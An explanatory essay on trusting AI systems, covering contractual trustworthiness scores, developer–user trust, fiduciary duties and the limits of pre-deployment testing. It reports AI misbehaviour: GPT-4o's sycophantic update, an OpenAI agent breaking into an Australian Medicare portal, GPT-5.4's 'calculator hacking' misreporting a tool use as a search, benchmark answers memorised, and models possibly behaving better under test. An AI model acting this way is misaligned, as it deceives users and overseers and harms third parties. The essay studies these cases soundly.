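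Shen gives no rule for the choice, but a simple one shows how stakes and scores interact. Let L be the harm to expect if the hospital stops checking and the contract turns out not to hold, and let c be the cost of checks that would prevent it, both over the same period. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − score) × L > c

At a score of 0.867, checking the draft is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about 7.5 times the cost of checking. At 0.993, the harm would have to be about 150 times the cost. Since listing a drug the patient isn't taking can kill someone, the hospital might well keep checking at either score. It could also check some parts more often than others, such as by comparing the follow-up plan with the record every time but the drug list only for patients on dangerous medicines.

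The rule doesn't count harm that the contract permits. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year could send out almost 200 summaries with invented drugs and still be within its 1% limit. If that limit is too generous, a high score doesn't show that the system is safe enough. The hospital has to consider the stakes when it writes the contract as well as when it acts on the score. The error rate of its doctors' own summaries would be a sensible starting point for the limit.

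### Contracts that are hard to write

Shen wants every requirement stated as behaviour that evaluators can measure. He admits that some requirements, such as ethical behaviour, are hard to express as computations, but concludes that people should work harder to define what they want.

The advice is good when a requirement is merely vague. For example, "The summary should be safe" can become a list of contracts about drugs, allergies and follow-up tests. The advice is less convincing when a requirement concerns more than the system's output. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a practitioner in retail banking defined trustworthiness as "a process that performs as planned, is auditable, and has strong traceability". The study describes a fundamental tension between such definitions and a technology whose output is probabilistic. A contract about error rates eases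 part of this tension, because the drafts can vary as long as few of them are wrong. But auditability and human oversight depend on arrangements among people, which no function of the drafts can measure.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify relying on an output. A system can be right on average without warning a doctor that a particular draft is doubtful. Karnatak and colleagues also require a system to communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest its outputs, and respect users' own knowledge. A contract could cover some of this. For example, the hospital could measure how often a draft flags a dose that the record leaves unclear. But they describe their conditions as principles, without a scoring method, and say that applying them will often take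 judgement in context. Whether a junior doctor can contest a draft depends not only on the software but also on how much time she has and whether her seniors will listen.

Fairness has the opposite problem, since there are too many ways to compute it. Jacovi and colleagues mention individual fairness (similar people get similar treatment), demographic parity (each group gets the same share of positive decisions) and equal error rates, and note that no system can satisfy all such measures. Suppose the hospital also wants a system that selects patients for a follow-up call. In one group of 100 patients, 40 need a call, and in another group of 100, only 20 do. A system that made no errors would have equal error rates, but it would select 40% of one group and 20% of the other, which violates demographic parity. To achieve both parity and equal error rates here, a system would have to select patients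 who need a call no more often than patients who don't, which would make it useless. The hospital can compute a score for either contract, but it can't use the scores to determine which contract is fair.

Open-ended use makes both D and the tasks hard to specify. It also allows many good answers, but that is easier to handle. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) presents a method for specifying the behaviour of AI agents in companies, in which a contract describes a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct output. The class can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. A contract for the chatbot could accept any reply that told the woman to see a doctor that day. But somebody has to think of blood clots before writing that contract, and people ask a general-purpose chatbot about almost anything, so no list of contracts will cover every serious failure. The mix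 of questions also changes as people find new uses for the product.

Some requests have no agreed answer to check against. For these, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) gives each recommendation a certificate that grades how well founded it is on a four-level scale, then compares the grades with how far people agree. With finer-grained versions of the grade and a sample of 100, stronger certificates went with greater human consensus for all seven models tested. This is a useful signal, but it does not show that a recommendation would fulfil a contract, because people can agree on bad advice.

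### Believing that a contract will hold

Mehrotra and colleagues point out that contractual trust does not imply appropriate trust, because a person's belief that a system will keep a contract, even a perfectly clear one, may have nothing to do with the system's actual trustworthiness. Under one definition in their review, a person's trust is appropriate if the likelihood she assigns to the system satisfying the contract equals the actual likelihood.

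This is easy to apply to a single draft, since a system that invents a drug in 1% of summaries has a 99% chance of not doing so in the next one. It is harder to apply to the hospital's contract, which requires the rate itself to be below 1%. That is either true or false, so the "actual likelihood" is 1 or 0, and even a careful evaluator who says 0.867 can't match it. Her scores can still be well calibrated in a weaker sense if, across many systems, about 87% of those she scores at 0.87 fulfil their contracts. A hospital judging only one system won't have enough cases to check this.

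Another approach is to judge how the person arrived at her belief. According to Karnatak and colleagues' summary, Andrea Ferrario considers a belief in a system's trustworthiness justified if it comes from a reliable assessment process, one that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. By this standard, the evaluator's 0.867 may be justified even if the system later fails.

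Appropriate trust and warranted trust usually go together, but they are different. The admirer of the polished interface may happen to trust a good model by exactly the right amount, so her trust is appropriate but unwarranted. A doctor's trust might rise and fall with the quality of the drafts but always be somewhat too high. Her trust is warranted on Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because the system's capability affects it, but she still overlooks errors she ought to catch. This could easily happen if she checks ten drafts a month, since a system that invents a drug in 5% of summaries has a 60% chance of producing ten clean ones in a row.

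## Whom does a user trust when a company runs the system?

A contractual trustworthiness score describes a system at the time of testing. The company that runs the system can replace the model the next day, tune it to serve someone else's interests, or keep quiet about a fault. A user who depends on the system therefore also depends on the company, whether or not she has thought about it. Shen calls this relation human-AI-human trust.

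### Two judgements of the system and one of the company

Shen breaks human-AI-human trust into three problems. The user and the company each have to judge how the system will behave, and the user also has to judge what the company will do with it. Shen compares this last problem to the one between two countries with nuclear weapons, which can agree that each other's missiles work as advertised and still not trust each other's intentions.

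A developer and a user can easily judge the same system differently. In Shen's example, a developer believes its product is accurate and fair, so it lets the product act with little human control. A user who has seen different evidence agrees that the product is accurate but doubts that it is fair. She would like a person to be more involved, but the developer has already fixed the level of human control. She can only choose whether to use the product, and she decides not to.

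The hospital and the company that sells it the drafting system could disagree in the same way, first because they have different evidence. Suppose the company has checked 500 summaries at its trial sites and found no invented drug, while the hospital has seen only a brochure. By the calculation in the previous section, the company's score for the contract on invented drugs is 0.993 and the hospital's is 0.01. Even if the company shares its results, the hospital may draw a different conclusion because it doubts that they apply to its own patients.

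The company and the hospital may also have different contracts in mind. The company may have counted invented drugs when the hospital was worried about missing scans. They may even mean different things by "trust". *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies* (Isaac, 2025) suggests that developers and deployers may use the word for reliance on knowledge that a whole process has produced, while users understand it in a more moral and personal sense and apply it to the answer in front of them. A company that advertises "trustworthy AI" could then be promising less than its customers think.

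Finally, the company and the hospital may disagree about how much harm an error would do. Suppose they agree on a score of 0.867, which makes checking every draft worthwhile if the harm is more than about 7.5 times the cost of a check. The company, which might lose a customer, puts the harm at five times that cost, so it would not have doctors check every draft. The hospital puts it at fifty times because it might lose a patient, so it would have them check.

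More testing could settle some of these disputes, but it would do little to solve the problem of trust between people. Five hundred error-free summaries are no evidence that the company will warn the hospital before changing the model. The hospital is also a deployer, so a patient who goes home with a model-drafted summary has to trust how the hospital uses the system. Through the hospital, she also depends on a company she may never have heard of.

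### Trusting people instead of testing the system

Few users could test a system properly. Shen points out that users who strongly trust the people behind a system can skip testing it, and people do seem to do so. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been affected by decisions made with AI, most of them job applicants. Both groups gave more weight to other people than to the system's features.

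Several of the practitioners thought that clients who trusted the development team would trust its product, and one said this trust began before the system existed. Another said users were more inclined to trust a system when they heard that others had found it useful. One job applicant connected trust in a system with trust in the employers who used it, and wanted them at least to tell applicants about it. Five of the seven people affected by decisions said the value of a certificate depended on who issued it.

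The study is small, and the researchers recruited partly from friends and colleagues. The project began in 2021, and the systems were decision aids rather than chatbots. The interviews also record what people believe influences their trust, which may differ from what actually influences it. The finding is still plausible, because most people have no better way to judge a machine than to ask someone who knows it.

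Whether it is wise to trust a system because of a person depends on what that person knows about it. One interviewee thought people trusted Tesla's products because they liked Elon Musk's personality, even if they did not benefit from the products in the end. That trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. A doctor who trusts the drafting system because a colleague audits it every month has better grounds, because she would probably hear if the drafts got worse.

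### Competence and alignment

Shen's analysis of the human problem is brief. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, all of whom worked at Google, go into more detail about what a user has to trust a developer for. They distinguish competence, which is having the capabilities to do what people expect, from alignment, which is fitting the user's values and interests. Alignment in this sense covers both benevolence and integrity from Mayer and colleagues' model. Users can have expectations about the competence and alignment of the assistant and also about those of its developer. For the hospital, this gives four questions:

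| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting system | Are the drugs and follow-up tests right? | Do the drafts serve the patient's next doctor, or the hospital's billing department? |
| Developer | Can its engineers find and repair a fault that an update introduces? | Would it delay a profitable update to protect patients? |

Even an assistant without motives can act against a user's interests, by accident or by design. In one of Manzini and colleagues' examples, a developer trains a medical assistant on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, and the assistant gives convincing but unsafe advice that the developer never intended. In another, designers make an assistant more likely to choose airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access, while its user thinks of it as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her. The second assistant might never make a mistake,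 so testing only for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

A developer therefore needs both good intentions and the skill to carry them out. Manzini and colleagues think researchers have neglected the danger of trusting that skill too much. Too little trust can also do harm, because people whom earlier technologies disadvantaged may fall further behind if they refuse an assistant that would have served them well.

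Manzini and colleagues look for evidence at three levels to judge whether trust is justified. The first is the design of the assistant, including tests of how people behave when they use it. But tests before release miss some behaviour that appears only with unusual requests or among very large numbers of users. The second level is the developer's own practices, such as internal review bodies, testing teams that are independent of the people building the product, and monitoring after release. Commercial pressure can weaken all of these practices, and Manzini and colleagues note that companies improve their reputation as soon as they sign a commitment but seldom suffer much for breaking it. For this reason, the third level is governance by outsiders such as regulators and auditors.

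A user needs less trust when there is good evidence of this kind. A patient may know nothing about a surgeon's motives and still be confident in her because of the licensing rules and laws she works under. The same could be true of an AI assistant, though Manzini and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain however much evidence there is. They do not settle how much evidence is enough. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the model and another builds the product. The company that trains the model controls it but cannot foresee every use, while the company that builds the product knows the use but may not have access to the model.

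### Advertising and divided loyalty

The holiday assistant has a built-in conflict of interest that its user would struggle to notice, because each hotel it books may look reasonable. An evaluator who could run the same request many times, with and without the payments, would be much more likely to detect it. The contract to test is that the assistant should recommend the same hotel whether or not the hotel has paid. One of the practitioners whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted a system's owner not to recommend things in the company's interest.

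Advertising does more harm the more it influences the system's answer. A labelled advertisement next to a list of hotels can leave the list unchanged, but a payment that changes the order of the list corrupts the advice. Even labelled advertisements give a company a reason to keep people talking, because it can show more of them in a longer conversation.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that such a conflict can arise without advertisers, and distinguishes three kinds of measure that a developer might use to train or adjust an assistant. Measures of actual benefit to users create no conflict. Measures of satisfaction are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the measure is misleading and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. Measures of engagement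 tied to retention or revenue involve a conflict from the start, so a subscription service that wants customers to renew could also have this problem.

Lange's solution is to treat some developers as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as the trustee of a family's money, has discretion over somebody else's important interests and has to use it for that person's benefit. Lange thinks that developers of assistants are in a similar position because they control the assistant's behaviour and memory, and users who come to rely on it over weeks or months cannot inspect or protect themselves against what the developers decide. They would have four duties:

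- Loyalty is putting the user's interests ahead of the developer's own where they conflict.
- Care is making competent and informed decisions, which includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for any one user to see.
- Candour is telling users what they need to know to protect themselves, including material changes to the assistant.
- Good faith is using the power to revise the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship the user has invested in.

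A fiduciary can break these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the family's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the family could not rely on her judgement. By the same reasoning, Lange does not require proof that an assistant's answers got worse before calling its developer disloyal.

Lange wants developers to eliminate conflicts of interest where they can and neutralise the rest, for example by separating the staff who answer for engagement figures from the staff who decide how the assistant behaves. If neither works, developers have to stop the conflicted activity. Neutralising a conflict is harder for an assistant than for a financial adviser, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while a developer may train the assistant on the engagement figures themselves.

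The most disputable step is the claim that developers have taken on these duties at all, since most would say they sold a product on stated terms. Control over someone's interests is not enough to create a fiduciary, since employers have that control over their staff without being their fiduciaries. Lange therefore relies on an implied undertaking, arguing that a company that designs an assistant to sound attentive and concerned has invited people to rely on it, whatever its terms of use disclaim. This argument resembles Hawley's implicit commitments and is reasonable for a companion app or an assistant that someone has used for months, but it is weaker for the woman who asked a chatbot one question about her calf.

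Critics of earlier versions of the proposal doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across whole platforms and feared that the label would displace stronger regulation. In response, Lange limits the proposal to extended use of assistants that a company hosts. It concerns how companies organise themselves and does not settle what a user could claim in court. Lange also acknowledges that a developer with a duty to detect slow harms has to watch its users more closely, which gives it more power over them.

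### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation of the model's sycophancy, published four days after the update was released, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI uses to score a model's answers during training. OpenAI believed that the changes together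 weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had a contract in its published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, but no test before release measured whether the model would fulfil it.

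The first of Shen's three problems to arise was OpenAI's misjudgement of its own system. Users then misjudged it too, because OpenAI expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. They had learned how far to trust ChatGPT from a different version. The problem between company and user is harder to assess. Thumbs-up ratings measure satisfaction, so on Lange's classification OpenAI failed in care, and arguably in candour by changing the model without notice. Keeping the flattery to retain users would have been disloyal, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days. However, the account of the launch decision comes from OpenAI, for which a testing error is a less damaging explanation than a commercial motive.

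OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its release, even when the metrics look good, and to announce updates, including subtle ones.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards as models acquired more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also say the earlier policy contained a commitment to pause. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that commitment.

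Anthropic's (2026) announcement, which did not mention pausing, gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The new version sets nonbinding public goals and provides for risk reports every three to six months, which outside experts will review in certain circumstances.

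The trust that failed here was between people. The new policy did not change how Claude answered anyone that day, so what customers had learned from testing it was still good evidence. But they had lost an assurance about how the company would act in the future. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

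Whether Anthropic did depends on what it had committed itself to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If that is right, he would have a complaint on Hawley's account despite the written policy's escape clause, because people can also make commitments in conversation.

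Anthropic's first reason also concerns the difficulty of judging the system. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A pledge to act when a model crosses a threshold is hard to keep or enforce if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it. But this doesn't explain why the company should give up the pledge when the answer is clear. The reasons about competition and acting alone address that more directly, and they concern Anthropic's position rather than what its models can do.

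### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

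Staff at the agency found the email the next day, but the news didn't reach the prime minister's office until nine days after the email was sent, so Australia was responsible for some of the delay. But OpenAI had chosen when to write and to whom, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for this at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough".

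Kwon gave two explanations. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him saying that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Both explanations are believable, and neither requires bad intentions. They suggest that nobody at OpenAI had decided in advance whom to tell and how soon.

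Two of Shen's problems arose in this case. OpenAI misjudged its own agent, and for almost eight weeks it seems not to have known what the agent had done. OpenAI then knew for four weeks before the Australian government did, which was a failure between people. The government's judgement of the system hardly mattered, because the agency was not using the agent and had no product to decline. Manzini and colleagues' scheme has a similar limit because it also starts from a user, although people outside that relationship can depend on a developer just as heavily. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

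Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and notifies affected parties even when it has only partial information. He also said it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That alert is better evidence than the apology, although it is one instance. Anthropic, a rival whose own agents have broken into other organisations' websites, told the hearing it would have reported such a breach within days, but this is only a prediction about its own behaviour.

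The hospital could ask its supplier to put such promises in writing before the system handles patients' records, with a deadline for reporting faults and the name of a person at the hospital who must receive the report.

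## How much can tests show before a system is put to use?

The hospital can learn what a supplier intends to do from the supplier's promises, but it has to test the drafting system to learn how it behaves. This means running the system on old records and having doctors check the drafts before any patient depends on one. Such behavioural testing needs only black-box access, which means that evaluators choose the inputs and judge the outputs without looking inside the model. If doctors find an invented drug in a draft, that proves the system can invent drugs. If they find none, however many drafts they check, the system could still invent one, but evaluators can put a likely upper limit on how often this happens.

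### The rule of three

The limit is easy to work out if the trials are independent. Let p be the true failure rate. The probability that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, n clean trials in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. The 200 clean summaries in the earlier example therefore put the rate of invented drugs below 1.5%. The hospital would need about 300 clean summaries to show that the rate is below its limit of 1%. If one summary contained an invented drug, it would need about 470 in total.

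*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies an exact version of the calculation to a program that uses language models to turn written requirements into engineering models. All 604 runs ended without an error, so the failure rate is below about 0.5%, but that figure holds only for the mix of prompts and models the researchers tested.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a service with a million uses a day would have ten failures a day. The hospital, with 20,000 discharges a year, would have about one every five years, but would need fifteen years of records to test for it. A computer could draft 300,000 summaries fairly quickly, but doctors would need 25,000 hours to check them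 at five minutes each.

### Reliability that testing cannot confirm

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical equipment in airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

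They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer for the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run without failure for some period has only even odds of running equally long again without failure. To give it even odds of surviving a billion hours, testers would first have to observe a billion hours of operation without failure, or about 114,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but their combined running time would still have to reach a billion hours.

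Littlewood and Strigini considered several other kinds of evidence that might make up for the limits of testing and found each too weak. If a developer's method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five projects. A formal proof applies to a description of the product, and the description may not match the product in use. Combining the evidence helps, but not dramatically. To believe after only a thousand hours of testing that a system will run for a million hours between failures, an observer must more or less have believed it before the test began.

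People have since quoted the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on the evidence that testers can feasibly collect. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is right. Language models add to the doubt about the oracle, because drafts cost almost nothing to produce but must be checked by a doctor with little time or by another fallible model.

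Tests can still support modest claims. The hospital can test a limit of 1%, which may be enough if its doctors' own summaries are worse. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Safety tests usually take one or a few answers to each request and record whether each answer is acceptable. But a model that samples its words at random can refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least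 one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a test with one answer per request would have rated the two models equal.

Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, and Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, draw samples from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. For a given request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is the average, over all samples x, of

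h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of that answer under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered copy. A harmful answer that the copy gives a thousand times as often as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a hospital that buys a closed system doesn't have, and it is only as good as the judge, which is another language model.

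A developer also wants to know about requests that nobody has made yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast the risk from a small set of test requests. They first estimate, for each request, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

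which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that among the riskiest requests the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to requests rarer than any in the test set.

The researchers used 900 requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. With the same margin, a forecast of one failure a month could mean anything from one every three days to one every ten months, but a test that found no failures would have given a developer no forecast at all. Across all the settings for this measure, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for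 a simpler statistical model. The researchers checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. They also assumed that later requests would be of the same kind, but people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

Both methods also require somebody to name the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a previously unseen kind of failure. The older Good–Turing estimate gives the basic idea. If doctors check 1,000 drafts and find five kinds of error exactly once each, the chance that the next draft contains a new kind is about 5 in 1,000. Many one-off errors suggest that other kinds have yet to appear. The newer limit stays valid no matter when testers stop, which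 matters because they tend to stop when the results look good. Somebody still has to decide which errors are of the same kind, and the paper repeats its main analysis using a different set of 451 categories made by a language model.

### Tests unlike real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system could be far more dependable at one site than at another.

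Rewording a request can be enough to change how a language model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the system. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewrites. A hospital should therefore be wary of test results from tidy, specially written patient records, because real notes contain abbreviations, copied paragraphs and contradictions between shifts.

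Developers with many users can test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an old model, deleting the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. OpenAI counts the misbehaviour in the replacements to forecast how often the new model will misbehave, then checks the forecast after release. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

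*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a technical report by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is more cautious. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came more from imperfect imitation of the live system, including its tools, than from changes in what users asked. In the team's preregistered test, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they did better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

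The study left out business customers, software that connects to the model directly, and conversations with attached files. A hospital's drafting system would probably fall into at least one of these groups, so OpenAI's forecasts would be of little use in predicting its behaviour. The hospital can imitate the method using its own past admissions, which resemble its future admissions more closely than any data a supplier has. Even then, a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better in the test.

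### Trials that fail together

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the hospital has the system draft ten summaries for each of 30 patients and finds no failures among the 300. If a patient's ten drafts tend to succeed or fail together, because the difficulty lies in the patient's record, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The upper limit on the failure rate is then near 10% instead of 1%.

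Tests are even less conclusive for agents, because the outcomes of separate attempts can depend on a common cause that the tester can't see. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) works out what a test record with no failures proves about an agent, but notes that its guarantee can fail for this reason. The guarantee can also fail if the agent improves from one attempt to the next, or if testers start it from prepared situations that differ from those it reaches in use.

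Dependence also limits the benefit of having a second model check the first, a popular remedy. Suppose one record in ten is hard, and each model independently misses an error in a tenth of the hard records and never in the others. Each model then misses an error in 1% of all records, and both miss one in 0.1%. That is ten times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying the two overall rates. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions made failures rarer, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because the same inputs were difficult for everyone.

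### Questions seen in training and faulty answer keys

Public tests have further weaknesses, and SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, had two of them. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after engineers had screened it for faults, and developers came to report their scores on it with nearly every new model.

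OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests rejected correct fixes because they required details missing from the description, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

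The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard for models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied it to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of those were solvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

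The models' training data had also included some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact official fix for one problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its solution from the problem's identification number alone. Memorizing the official fix helps a model pass the faulty test, because the fix contains the function name that the test demands. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people use, but its audit found memorized answers in its own model as well as in its competitors'.

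OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks' checks again rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, that score must include passes on some broken tasks.

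A model's score on a published medical examination could partly reflect memorized answers. The hospital's own unpublished records are a safer test, provided that the supplier has never trained on them. Evaluators should compare each draft with the patient's record rather than with the summary that a doctor wrote at the time, because otherwise a draft that correctly lists a scan the doctor forgot will lose marks.

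A test can have correct answers, new questions and independent trials and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. For example, passing an exam that tests medical knowledge may not show that a system can write a discharge summary, which can require finding one changed dose in six weeks of notes.

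### The same request, a different answer

Developers can switch off the random choice of words by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the likeliest token. Even at this setting, repeating the same request often produces different answers.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

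Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines traced the variation mainly to the number of other people using the service, whereas many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server handles requests in batches, and batch size affects how it groups its additions, so the rounding changes with the load. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and every later word depends on the one chosen.

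This qualifies Shen's argument that the same input and seed always give the same output, because a served model's output also depends on other users' traffic, which neither the hospital nor its evaluators control. Thinking Machines published code that removes this effect, so the variation comes from how companies run their models, not from the models themselves. Where a company hasn't removed it, a doctor who reports a bad draft may find that nobody can reproduce it, and evaluators who ran each record once have seen only one of the drafts the model could produce for that record.

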